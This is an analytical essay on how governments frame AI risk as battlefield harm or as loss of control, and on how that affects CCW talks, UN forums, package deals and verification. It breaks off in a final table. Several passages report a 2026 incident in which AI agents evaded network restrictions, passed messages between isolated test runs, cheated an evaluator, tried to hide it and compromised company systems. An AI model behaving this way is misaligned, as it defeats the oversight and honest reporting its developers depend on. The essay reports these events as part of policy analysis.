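# How governments frame AI risk, as battlefield harm or as loss of control, and what that does to treaty talks

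## The two risks and the forums where governments discuss them

Borenstein (2026), in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, described world leaders' debate about artificial intelligence at the UN General Assembly in September 2026 as killer robots versus super intelligence. The phrase, from an Associated Press report, fits that week's speeches only loosely, since Donald Trump used "super intelligence" as a new name for AI and dismissed the warnings. But it reflects a lasting difference between governments. Some treat AI mainly as a danger on today's battlefields, and others mainly as a technology that could escape human control.

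Each view is a framing, a way of presenting a problem that emphasizes some causes, victims and remedies over others. Battlefield harm means death, injury or unlawful attack caused by AI in weapons or targeting, now or in the near future. Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop them. People often associate loss of control with superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work, but less capable systems could also fit the definition.

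The best-known recent case of battlefield harm is the strike on a primary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American air and missile campaign. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that over 170 people died, most of them students. Senior US officials said the Pentagon relied in this campaign on the Maven Smart System, a program that merges intelligence data and recommends targets. It is less clear how much the software contributed to this strike. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's account of a Bloomberg investigation, lists over-reliance on AI alongside flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images and staffing cuts. Maven advises people who then decide, so it is not an autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets without further human action once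 activated.

Somalia is another case besides Minab. The casualty-recording group Airwars studied the early American use of AI targeting there, and *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reported that civilian harm rose after the AI was introduced, with no evidence that the AI had reduced it. The timing does not prove that the software caused the rise.

Loss of control has no equivalent of Minab, but a warning case occurred in 2026. Between May and July, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) got past network restrictions during OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, they passed messages between test runs that should have been isolated from one another, cheated an evaluator and then tried to cover this up, and compromised some of the systems of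 OpenAI and of Hugging Face, another AI company. No human directed the individual steps, but people eventually stopped the agents, so the incident meets only half of the definition above. The Panel, a group of experts that the General Assembly set up in 2025, uses a slightly wider definition. Its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) applies the term whenever people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an AI system that acts on its own. Because of the word "reliably", this could include a system that people managed to stop but could not have counted on stopping.

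### Four differences between the framings

The two risks differ most plainly in timing. Battlefield harm has already happened, and its dates and casualties are on record. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gave no probability or date for severe loss of control, though it added that halting the agents in 2026 does not show that people will keep control of more capable ones. A government that wants a record of damage before it accepts new rules will find one for battlefield harm but very little for loss of control.

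The framings also differ on the cause of harm. In war, the law holds a person or state responsible: the commander who ordered the attack or the government that fielded the weapon. In loss of control, the system itself departs from what its makers wanted, usually inside a private company. Both attributions are disputed by critics who want to move the blame from the machine to the organisation around it. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the UN experts treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery about models, and so drew attention away from ordinary company liability. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) makes a similar argument about Minab. It rejects the question of whether an AI system mistook a school for a military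 target as too narrow, because AI may have amplified existing failures rather than created the faulty intelligence.

The two risks also differ in who is likely to be harmed. Battlefield harm falls on people in war zones, often citizens of a state that has no say over the other side's software. Loss of control could begin in the country that developed the system. The agents of summer 2026, for example, compromised their own developer's systems. A well-armed state can expect to use autonomous weapons more often than it suffers from them, but it has no similar advantage against a system that nobody can stop. This argument follows from the definitions of the two risks and doesn't show that governments actually reason this way.

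The two risks call for different remedies. For autonomous weapons, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Palayer and Bruun, 2025) describes growing support for a two-tier scheme that would prohibit some types and limit the rest. States disagree about the limits. States including New Zealand, Pakistan and Palestine wanted to keep such weapons out of areas with civilians and allow them to target only objects, not people. Germany, Israel and the United Kingdom answered that legality depends on the context. Remedies for loss of control start much earlier, during development. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI examined incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layered safeguards, all of which aviation, medicine and cybersecurity already use. Because weapons rules bind armed forces and these measures bind developers, neither can replace the other.

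Military risks from AI can also be long-term and involve loss of control, so the two risks do not divide neatly into near-term military ones and long-term civilian ones. Garcia (2026), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, names AI in nuclear command, control and communications as the most serious long-term risk of military AI. It could cause false alarms in early-warning systems, open new routes for cyberattack, and weaken a state's confidence that it could still retaliate after a first strike. Garcia also imagines wars at machine speed, in which people lose control of an escalation that they started.

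Palayer and Bruun also mention near-term harms from civilian AI, such as disinformation, easier cybercrime, and models that could help malicious actors make chemical or biological weapons. The two debates use the word "control" differently. In Geneva in 2024, most states, with the notable exception of Russia, agreed that the law already prohibits autonomous weapons whose effects and behaviour nobody can reasonably anticipate or control. Control there means a commander's control over one weapon, while the other debate is about human control over AI systems in general.

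### The forums

The forums where governments discuss these risks differ in subject, membership and the number of objectors needed to block a decision. In the table, "frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the "consensus rule" is the practice of passing a decision only if no participating state objects.

| Forum | Subject | Members | Decision rule | Can it make law? |
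|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), Geneva | Weapons with excessive or indiscriminate effects | 128 states | Consensus | Yes, through protocols that bind the states that join them |
| CCW expert group | Autonomous weapons | Open to CCW parties | Consensus | No; it drafts text for the CCW |
| UN General Assembly | Any subject, civilian or military | 193 states | Two-thirds on important questions, otherwise a simple majority | Not by resolution, but it can open treaty talks and adopt a treaty text |
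| First Committee of the Assembly | Disarmament and international security | The same 193 states | Simple majority | No; it sends draft resolutions to the Assembly |
| UN Security Council | International peace and security | 15 states, five of them permanent | Nine votes and no veto from a permanent member | It can bind all UN members |
| AI summits, from Bletchley Park (2023) onward | Frontier AI at first, later AI more broadly | States and companies that the host invites | Each state decides whether to sign | No |
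| REAIM summits on military AI, from 2023 | Responsible military use of AI | Invited states, companies, researchers and civil society | Each state decides whether to endorse | No |
| UN scientific panel on AI | Evidence on non-military AI | 40 experts, serving in a personal capacity | The panel settles its own findings | No |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | International AI governance | UN member states, with other participants | Discussion | No |
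| Direct talks between the United States and China | Whatever both agree to discuss | Two states | Both must agree | Yes, if they conclude a treaty |

The figure for the CCW dates from November 2026 and comes from Ziegler (2026), *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. The Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, which UN documents shorten to "GGE on LAWS", has led the Geneva discussions since 2017. The Netherlands launched the REAIM series, whose name stands for Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain.

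The subjects each forum covers matter almost as much as its voting rules. The CCW is an instrument of international humanitarian law, the law governing conduct in war, and its expert group considers autonomous weapons mostly under that law. Researchers at SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, note complaints that this leaves too little room for human rights, unintended escalation and strategic stability. They add that the group's draft description of an autonomous weapon would not cover decision-support systems. That would leave the software behind American targeting in Iran outside the main forum on AI weapons. The UN scientific panel, by contrast, has a mandate that covers only the non-military domain. A military planning system that began to act against its operators' intentions could therefore fall outside the scope of both bodies.

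The General Assembly and the Security Council can take up either risk. The Council held a meeting on AI on 23 September 2026, and the planned speakers included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. Officials also do not always keep to a forum's remit. Global Issues' *From AI to 'killer robots'* (2026) recounts that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, opened the first Global Dialogue in July 2026 by warning that AI chips for civilian use were moving to the battlefield.

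Critics of the CCW have long argued that the consensus rule lets a handful of states hold up a treaty that most governments want. The obvious alternative is the General Assembly, where no single state can stop a decision. SIPRI's researchers are wary of treating this as a simple improvement. Some states value the CCW because it can adopt nothing without their agreement, and it is one of the few places where the major powers still discuss arms control. Garcia also worries that the Assembly route may fail to win over those powers, since a state that cannot block a treaty can still refuse to join it.

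### From a vote to a treaty

News reports often run together four acts that commit a government to very different degrees.

The least demanding step a government can take is to vote for a General Assembly resolution. The vote puts its opinion on record, and the resolution recommends action without requiring it. By Garcia's count, 164 states voted in favour when a resolution on autonomous weapons first came to a vote in 2023. They approved only a request that the Secretary-General collect states' views and report on them, so the large majority is weak evidence of how many governments would accept a ban.

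Signing a declaration goes further, because the government makes commitments in its own name. These are political, however, and no court or inspector enforces them. At the 2024 REAIM summit in Seoul, 63 countries adopted a "Blueprint for Action" with 20 actions on responsible military AI, according to Palayer and Bruun. A country that joins and then ignores the blueprint faces no penalty. China took part in the summit but did not join.

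A negotiating mandate is a forum's decision to start bargaining over a text. It creates no rules for AI, but its wording can settle in advance matters such as the subject, the deadline, the legal form and who may block the result. The expert group's mandate up to 2026 was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". That language let supporters and opponents of a treaty take part in the same talks for three years, because the instrument could be a protocol or something with no legal force. The November 2026 conference kept some of this ambiguity. States are now to "elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), a news site's summary of a Guardian report.

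Only a treaty or a protocol to one is binding, meaning that it creates legal duties for the states that join it. Negotiators adopt a text, governments sign it, and each state then ratifies it, often after a vote in its parliament. The treaty takes effect once enough states have ratified it. Signing is therefore a step towards a full legal duty under a treaty, but it is usually the last step for a declaration. Governments do not have to agree on a declaration before they negotiate a treaty, so a majority in the General Assembly could open treaty talks on a subject that no summit declaration has covered.

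### Blocking, redirection or little difference

Governments' differing priorities may block agreements, redirect them, or make little difference. They block an agreement when it fails because the parties rank the risks differently. They redirect an agreement when they move it to another forum, subject, legal form or set of parties. For example, they might lead to a declaration in place of a treaty, or a deal between two governments in place of one among 128. They may make little difference because states refuse limits on weapons they want to keep regardless of how they rank the risks, or because the consensus rule lets any objector veto an agreement for any reason.

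A conference could fail just as easily because governments ranked the risks differently as because they all ranked them alike and one of them wanted the weapons. Evidence that different rankings blocked a treaty therefore has to show that the objecting governments ranked the risks differently and that this led them to refuse, apart from military interest and the voting rule. Evidence that different rankings redirected the talks has to connect the agreement governments reached with the one they rejected, because two forums working on different risks at the same time may be unrelated.

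## How a difference in priorities could block or redirect an agreement

A government's framing of AI risk and its vote on a treaty may have the same cause. A state with a large drone programme, for example, might both play down battlefield harm and reject a weapons treaty because it wants the drones. A campaign that changed that state's framing would not change its vote. Finding out whether framing matters therefore requires some idea of where it comes from. Six explanations are plausible, and several may hold for one government.

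### Why a government might adopt one framing

The simplest explanation for the difference in priorities is exposure to attack. If so, a government's statements on autonomous weapons should become more urgent after strikes on its own territory or a neighbour's, and similar governments at peace should show less concern. But exposure also gives a state a reason to arm. Kallenborn (2025) notes in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* that both Ukraine and Russia have built and fielded more than a million drones. The prediction is therefore clearest for exposed states that cannot build such weapons themselves.

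Non-Proliferation eLearning's *Autonomy in Weapons Systems*, however, attributes the difficulty of reaching consensus mostly to the enormous military significance of autonomy to states, including the five permanent members of the Security Council and countries such as Israel, Japan and Australia. If this is right, a government's resistance to a treaty should depend on its arsenal and procurement plans, whatever it thinks about superintelligence. These governments should also give way fairly easily on weapons they do not much want.

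A domestic AI industry could push a government in two directions. Officials who talk regularly to frontier developers will hear more about loss of control, but also about the cost of limiting AI development. So one would expect governments with leading AI companies to discuss loss of control more than equally well-armed governments without them, but also to resist binding limits on training. The industry's influence is getting harder to separate from that of military advantage. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes partnerships between defence contractors and prominent AI companies to build military tools on frontier models.

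Which ministry leads may also matter. In *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources*, Raustiala and Victor (2004) studied how governments came to treat seeds and plant genes as property. Environment ministries dominated the talks on the biodiversity convention and pushed for sharing the profits from genetic resources. Trade and finance ministers from largely the same countries wrote the World Trade Organization's rules, which treated property rights as a way to encourage innovation. If AI works similarly, a government should emphasize different risks in Geneva and at an AI summit in the same month, and its emphasis should shift when another ministry takes over.

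Governments also differ in how far ahead they look. One that heavily discounts the future will rank loss of control below harms that are already happening. It is likely to become more concerned when an incident makes the danger look near, as the escape of OpenAI's agents in 2026 might have done. A government that looks further ahead would probably have been concerned already, and its record on other slow or uncertain dangers should show similar foresight.

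The last explanation is pressure from campaigns and scientists. In *Pitting Existential Risks Against Near-Term AI Risks is a False Dichotomy*, Ashby names Rishi Sunak, Elon Musk and the philosopher Nick Bostrom among those leading the debate on existential risk, which is backed by funders such as Open Philanthropy. Other researchers and groups, including Joy Buolamwini and the Algorithmic Justice League, press for attention to present harms, though these are mostly bias and deepfakes and so only a rough parallel to battlefield harm. If campaigns are the cause, official language should change after contact with them and borrow their terms. The Future of Life Institute is hard to place, because Ashby lists it on the existential side but it has also campaigned for years against autonomous weapons.

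### The cost of having no agreement

A framing affects a negotiation only if it changes which deals a government would accept. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) gives the standard account, which treats a negotiation as two games played at once. At Level I, negotiators bargain with one another. At Level II, each needs approval at home from a parliament, the armed forces, ministries or interest groups. A country's "win-set" is the set of all Level I agreements that would get this approval. A deal is possible only where the win-sets overlap, so larger win-sets make agreement more likely.

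People at home compare a proposed deal with having no deal. Putnam argues that the less they would lose without an agreement, the smaller the win-set, or range of deals they would approve. Much of framing's effect on treaty talks could come through this comparison. Officials who regard loss of control as the main danger may tolerate having no weapons treaty, and so accept only a very favourable one. Officials who fear drones above all may feel the same about a treaty on frontier AI. This can happen even if neither group opposes the other's treaty in principle.

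A cabinet split between the two framings could have more deals open to it than a cabinet united behind one. Putnam imagines two possible agreements, A and B. Suppose 45% of those who must approve a deal would accept A but prefer no agreement to B, another 45% hold the reverse view, and the remaining 10% would accept either. Each agreement then has 55% support, so both are in the win-set. If instead 90% would accept only A and 10% would accept either, only A is in the win-set.

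### Attention and diplomats

Work on one risk could displace work on the other most directly by taking up the time of the people who would negotiate. Ashby describes a debate over where governments and multilateral bodies should put limited resources, but rejects it as a false choice because they can and should address both risks. Fujimoto and Benz are more worried. They write that AI researchers' focus on superintelligence may not adequately address the immediate problems of military AI, and they want those researchers to work on arms control.

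Surveys and experiments would have to test whether concern about one risk crowds out concern about the other, but the theory indicates where to look. A small foreign ministry may have the same two or three people covering weapons talks and AI summits, while the United States and China can staff both. Competition for attention should therefore reduce participation by a treaty's supporters more than by its most powerful opponents, and it doesn't explain a great power's refusal well. A better sign of it would be small delegations leaving one set of talks, or no longer submitting proposals there, as the other set grows.

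### The choice of forum

Governments with different priorities also have reason to pursue them in different forums. Raustiala and Victor call a group of partially overlapping institutions with no hierarchy among them a "regime complex". Nobody in such a system can declare that one forum's rules override another's, so each government looks for the forum that suits it. For example, developing countries used the UN Food and Agriculture Organization, where they had a majority, to declare in 1983 that plant genetic resources were the common heritage of mankind. The United States took its demands for stronger patents to trade negotiations, where it could offer access to its market in return.

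States also sometimes deliberately write rules in one forum that conflict with those of another, a tactic that Raustiala and Victor call strategic inconsistency. The conflict then sets the agenda for later talks. Supporters of a weapons treaty could, for example, try to have the General Assembly adopt a stricter definition of human control than the Geneva expert group can agree on.

Negotiations can change forum for reasons other than differing priorities. Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001), in *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, note that the countries producing most patents moved intellectual property from its own UN agency to the World Trade Organization because enforcement was better there. Vetoes can also prompt a move. Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, recount how a group of states, frustrated by vetoes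 in the CCW, launched the Oslo Process on cluster munitions in 2007. Participants committed to a shared goal before the talks began, set a two-year deadline, allowed voting and included civil society groups. The resulting convention has 111 signatories, which do not include the United States, Russia or China. If talks on autonomous weapons also leave the CCW, its consensus rule would be enough to explain the move.

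### Issue linkage, with a worked example

A difference in priorities can also make a bargain possible. If two states care most about different subjects, each can give way on the one it values less. This is a form of issue linkage, which joins two subjects in one bargain so that a gain on one can offset a loss on the other. Koremenos and colleagues expect states to link more issues when their interests differ more, when one issue's burdens and benefits fall on different states, and when an agreement on one issue alone would be hard to enforce.

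This toy example uses invented numbers. Two blocs, military powers and exposed states, are considering two deals, a treaty on autonomous weapons and an agreement on frontier AI. Each number is a deal's value to a bloc compared with no deal, which counts as zero.

| Toy example | Military powers | Exposed states | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons treaty alone | −2 | +5 | Military powers veto it |
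| Frontier AI agreement alone | +4 | −1 | Exposed states veto it |
| Both as a package | +2 | +4 | Both accept |
| Package, if military powers value the frontier deal at only +1 | −1 | +4 | Military powers veto it |

Each deal fails on its own because it leaves one bloc worse off. When the two are combined, the military powers lose 2 on weapons and gain 4 on frontier AI, while the exposed states gain 5 on weapons and lose 1 on frontier AI. The package succeeds because the blocs have different priorities. In the last row, the military powers are less worried about loss of control, or less convinced that the agreement would prevent it, so their gain on frontier AI no longer covers their loss on weapons and the package fails.

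Greater military interest could cause the same failure. If the frontier agreement stays at +4 for the military powers, but a weapons treaty is worth −5 to them rather than −2 because they have found more uses for the weapons, the package is again worth −1 and they veto it again. An observer who saw only the veto could not tell whether concern about loss of control or military interest had changed.

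The example rests on strong assumptions. Each bloc acts as a single player, knows its own values and reports them honestly. The values can be added up, both blocs have a veto, everyone keeps every promise, and there are no side payments. If side payments were allowed and the two blocs' numbers measured the same thing, both blocs could accept the failed package, since it still produces a joint gain of 3. The exposed states could pay the military powers something worth between 1 and 4, and both would come out ahead.

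The assumption that states will keep their promises is probably the least realistic. Once the package is in force, the military powers would do better to comply with the frontier half and break the weapons half, which gives them a payoff of 4 instead of 2. If exposed states expect the frontier half to hold regardless, and put the chance that the weapons half holds at *p*, the package is worth 5*p* − 1 to them. They should accept it whenever *p* is above one in five, even if they think the weapons half will probably fail. If the weapons half were worth less to them, they would need more confidence that it would hold.

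Governments struck a package deal at the Bonn summit of 1978, Putnam's main case. West Germany agreed to a fiscal stimulus of 1% of national output, Japan promised to work towards 7% growth, and the United States committed itself to freeing domestic oil prices. They carried out nearly all of the deal. According to Putnam, a powerful minority in each country already favoured the policy that foreigners were demanding, and the summit gave that minority the leverage to win at home. An AI package might similarly need officials inside the military powers who already want limits on autonomous weapons.

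Linking issues also has drawbacks. Koremenos and colleagues note that bargaining takes longer, any party can hold up the whole package to extract more, and failure on one subject can bring down the others. Ministries within a government may also have different priorities. In the law of the sea negotiations, the US Defense Department cared most about shipping lanes and the Interior Department about seabed mining. Putnam warns that if each department sets the national position on "its" issue, the combined package will almost certainly be unacceptable abroad. On plant genes, Raustiala and Victor found that trade-offs between issues mattered little. Countries reached agreement in the broad forums because there was a public deadline and it was difficult to hold up so many other subjects over this one, and the texts were often vague enough to hide the disagreements.

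Trading one AI agreement for the other would also require a forum that covers both. States can't negotiate a frontier AI agreement in the CCW or a weapons protocol at an AI summit. In the toy example, both deals fail when each is moved to its own specialised forum, even when the military powers value the frontier agreement at +4, so redirecting an agreement can end up blocking it. The General Assembly could take up both subjects, as could direct talks between the United States and China, but exposed states would have no seat at the direct talks.

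### Vetoes

Under a consensus rule, the most reluctant government decides whether an agreement passes. Suppose nine military powers value the frontier agreement at +4 and a tenth values it at +1. The package is worth +2 to each of the nine and −1 to the tenth, so it would pass by majority vote but fail under consensus. A fairly small difference in how one government frames the risk could therefore block a treaty that the other nine wanted.

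Koremenos and colleagues expect individual states to have less control as an institution's membership grows, because a large group can decide very little if its members have vetoes. The CCW does not fit this pattern well, presumably because some members value their veto too much to give it up.

Legislators at home can also block an agreement. In the US, 34 of the 100 senators are enough to stop a treaty. Putnam points out that a negotiator with difficult constituents can win concessions by insisting that a proposal would never pass at home. If both sides try this, their win-sets, the agreements each could get approved at home, may no longer overlap. This tactic also makes official explanations harder to believe, since a government may have reasons to exaggerate its domestic constraints.

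### What inspectors could check

A government might rank both risks equally and still treat the two agreements differently because it thinks it could detect cheating on only one of them. Autonomy is largely a matter of code. Kallenborn explains that it may be just a setting, and that an autonomous weapon may look exactly like a remotely operated one from the outside. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC, 2018) wants a treaty but considers it "virtually impossible" to verify that software contains no autonomous option. It proposes checking attacks instead of weapons. Armed forces would keep tamper-proof records of each engagement and, on request, give a treaty body the records of a particular attack to show that a human had direct control.

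Kallenborn also favours checking after use. Very fast reactions, or hundreds of drones adapting together to events, would suggest that no human was choosing the targets. Investigators could also examine wreckage. A drone that could not receive remote commands probably acted alone, while one without a specialised AI chip probably did not. Encryption and self-destruct devices limit this method, and the result can be inconclusive, as it was after a strike in Libya. A 2021 UN report alleged that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had hunted down retreating soldiers there, but the head of Turkey's defence industry agency denied it. *AI Verification*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a way to inspect weapons before use. Outsiders would examine only enough of the software to confirm that any AI cannot control certain functions, such as the use of force.

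A large training run is much easier to see. Daley (2026) notes in *Proving the Negative* that it needs thousands of advanced chips, cooling and a power supply, and that it generates evidence before the model is finished. An agreement could therefore set a compute threshold, which *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) defines as the amount of computing power above which a violation becomes possible. The parties would specify which types of chip count, find them, and check that nobody was using more than the permitted amount for forbidden training. Under the scheme in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), a monitored data centre could run existing models but not train large new ones. Inspectors would very likely know about the big clusters, but they could miss small secret ones, where research on better algorithms could continue.

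Verifying limits on computing power also presents problems, so the two subjects don't divide neatly into one that can be verified and one that can't. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) stresses that computing power has far more legitimate uses than the fissile material that nuclear inspectors track. The same cluster may serve a commercial product and an intelligence agency. Daley describes a resulting loop in which a state restricts inspectors' access because it fears spying, the other side becomes less certain and demands more access, and the fear of spying grows. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that if monitoring the chips fails to win trust, states might have to reveal everything they run or, as a last resort, switch their chips off and let a rival's inspectors confirm it. A compute limit also governs the size of a training run, which is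 only a proxy for what a model can do. Fujimoto and Benz recall that inspectors under a Cold War missile treaty could tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one by its neutron emissions. No comparable physical measurement reveals whether an AI system will behave dangerously.

Governments also decide how much uncertainty to accept. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to police a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgments about acceptable doubt. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that required intrusive inspection.

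Many treaties have no verification. Wan and colleagues examined 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40% had no oversight. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that the Biological Weapons Convention lacks formal verification and that states have violated it. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand an inspection at short notice, but none ever has. So the difficulty of checking software can't by itself explain the absence of a weapons treaty. It may explain why a treaty would be weak, and it gives a reluctant state a respectable objection. If a government rejects a weapons treaty as unverifiable but accepts unverified promises on frontier AI, verification is probably not its real reason for refusing.

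### Do autonomous weapons belong to both framings?

The analysis so far treats the two risks as separate. *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*, a 2020 post written for the Future of Life Institute, argues that they overlap, and that people worried about the worst outcomes of AI should want a weapons treaty for their own reasons. If governments agreed, they would not need a package. In the toy example, the military powers would support the weapons treaty instead of opposing it if its value to them rose by more than 2.

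Part of the argument is that a treaty on autonomous weapons would be practice for the harder problem of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks), because both involve races between rivals, secrecy, unpredictable behaviour and a need for cooperation with armed forces. A sceptic who replied under the post doubted that the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines had taught anyone much about coordinating on general AI, and thought civilian technology would be an easier place to start. The author answered that an agreement on something armies care little about would prove little, and preferred the Biological Weapons Convention as a model. That convention has a record of violations, which makes it an awkward precedent.

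The post also argues that small anti-personnel drones could be weapons of mass destruction, since one person could use them to kill very many people. Assuming that each drone costs $100, half of them succeed, and delivery doubles the cost, it estimates $400 per death, or $40 million for 100,000 deaths. The sceptic objected that such cheap drones fly only about 100 metres, that their noise would warn people to go indoors, and that hundreds of thousands of them would need an industrial effort beyond any terrorist group. Ukraine and Russia have since fielded million-drone fleets, which shows that states can handle that many drones, but not that a swarm could find and kill individuals on that scale. The objection about terrorists still seems reasonable.

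The most important claim is that escalation at machine speed could end in nuclear war. The post puts the chance of nuclear war between major powers over the next few decades at 0.5% to 20% and the deaths at 1 to 7 billion. Raising that chance by a tenth of its value would cause between about 500,000 and 150 million more deaths on average. Replacing soldiers with machines could also save lives. If autonomy saves *S* soldiers but raises the probability of a nuclear war that kills *N* people by Δ*p*, it causes more deaths than it prevents whenever Δ*p* × *N* is greater than *S*. With 50,000 soldiers saved and a billion deaths in a nuclear war, an increase of 0.005 percentage points is enough to cancel the benefit.

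Such a calculation depends almost entirely on Δ*p*, which nobody has measured. The sceptic thought it could be negative, since a clash that destroys machines gives leaders less to avenge than one that kills soldiers. State-based conflicts were then killing about 87,000 people a year, and if replacing soldiers cut those deaths by a quarter, it might also save some 650,000 lives over thirty years. But the sceptic accepted that a 10% rise in nuclear risk would outweigh this, and later conceded that escalation mattered much more than some of the direct effects.

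A problem that matters more for treaty talks, raised by another commenter, is that participants in an arms race may all know they would be better off with restraint and still fail to achieve it, because each gains by defecting. Convincing a military power that autonomous weapons are a catastrophic risk would make it want everyone to stop, but not make it willing to stop first or to trust a promise it can't check.

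Fujimoto and Benz give a more recent reason to expect the two concerns to overlap. If armed forces build frontier models into command systems, they also bring in any tendency those models have to deceive or escalate, so a civilian safety problem becomes a military one. This overlap is an argument for some joint rules.

### Predictions

- If differing priorities block agreements, then among states with similar arsenals, those that rank loss of control higher should refuse a weapons treaty more often. Their ranking should be on record before the bargaining starts, and they should soften when someone offers progress on the risk they care about.
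- If differing priorities redirect agreements, then a proposal that fails in one forum should reappear elsewhere with many of the same sponsors, in a form closer to their main concern. The move should follow a change in priorities or in the lead ministry, and a veto alone should not be enough to account for it.
- If differing priorities have little effect, then refusals should follow military capability and the voting rule. Governments should change their framing without changing their votes, and states that reject binding limits on weapons should mostly reject them on frontier AI too.

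## What weapons documents and frontier AI documents each leave out

On 4 September 2026 the CCW expert group adopted its report on autonomous weapons, and on 21 September Finland and Norway launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Human control is central to both texts, but it means control over an attack in the weapons report and over a model in the Call.

Governments wrote the expert group's report and the Call under very different rules. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcript, the group's chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said the group had met formally for 30 days over three years. Any of the 128 parties could have stopped the report. The Call is about 240 words long, and a leader who disliked it could leave it unsigned.

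### The expert group's report

The report covers lethal autonomous weapon systems. According to paragraph 25, such a system combines at least one weapon with technological components, and together they can identify, choose and attack a target, causing loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The legal scholar Aurel Sari quotes the paragraph in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). The group calls this description a working characterization, which leaves states free to define the weapons differently in a later treaty.

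According to a United Nations transcript of the last day, In den Bosch put some interpretations on record before the adoption. Whether a system fits the description depends on what it can do, whatever its designers built it for. A system intended to destroy empty vehicles would presumably still count if it could also attack occupied ones. It also depends on how precisely people choose the target. A weapon that soldiers send against one particular formation they have identified seems to fall outside the description, while one that they give a category, such as tanks, and that selects which tanks to attack stays inside.

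The wording changed late in the talks. The CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) still referred to a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and components, and did not mention loss of life. Sari thinks that dropping functional integration may have widened the scope. Under the old wording, a weather station that sends data to a missile battery was not part of the weapon, because the battery can fire without it. Under the new wording, sensors and analytical software in a military network might count as parts of an autonomous weapon merely because they could contribute to an attack. States might then have to review the legality of equipment that is not itself a weapon. In den Bosch maintained that the meaning had not changed. The new reference to loss of life, by contrast, would seem to exclude systems that could only destroy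 equipment.

The report addresses the harm done by unlawful attacks. Just Security's *Expert Backgrounder* explains that the group concentrated on three principles of humanitarian law, which require armed forces to tell fighters from civilians (distinction), avoid excessive civilian harm (proportionality) and take care when planning a strike (precautions in attack). According to In den Bosch's summary, the agreed elements affirm that this law applies, require "control and human judgment" to ensure compliance, list ways to reduce risk over a weapon's life, and cover responsibility and accountability.

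States cut much of the text before adopting it, partly at the insistence of Russia and the United States. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists deleted references to design and development, ethics, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. States also narrowed the legal scope from all international law to humanitarian law. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) had asked for a ban on autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly. It was still arguing for one in December, in *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026).

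Most of the remaining duties fall on states. Horan, Ellison and Spangenberg (2026), in *Human Responsibility and Accountability*, found few direct obligations on the companies that develop autonomous capabilities. The expert group's report is also not a treaty, as France reminded the other delegations the day before the group adopted it (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* transcript, 2026). The group only recommended that the November conference endorse the elements and decide what to do next.

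### The Finnish-Norwegian call

The Finnish president's website has the full text of *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The list of names begins with Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, then Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and its prime minister, Petteri Orpo. About twenty governments and the European Commission signed the statement, which remains open to others. The United States and China did not sign.

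The Call's signatories warn of "serious risks to safety and security" from frontier models. They cite AI systems that got around testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and entered real-world systems without permission. These examples closely match the OpenAI incident of that summer, though the signatories name no company. They do not mention weapons, armed forces or war. They also do not mention superintelligence, which makes the Call a fairly restrained example of the loss-of-control framing.

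They make three requests:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model's capabilities cross a threshold.

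The requests are vague. The signatories ask companies for "mandatory" testing but do not promise laws that would compel it. They do not define a frontier model or propose any thresholds. They also do not ask anyone to slow down or stop training, or to show that a model can be switched off.

| | Expert group's report, 4 September 2026 | Call for Control, 21 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm named | Attacks that break humanitarian law | Risks to safety and security from models that evade safeguards and enter other systems |
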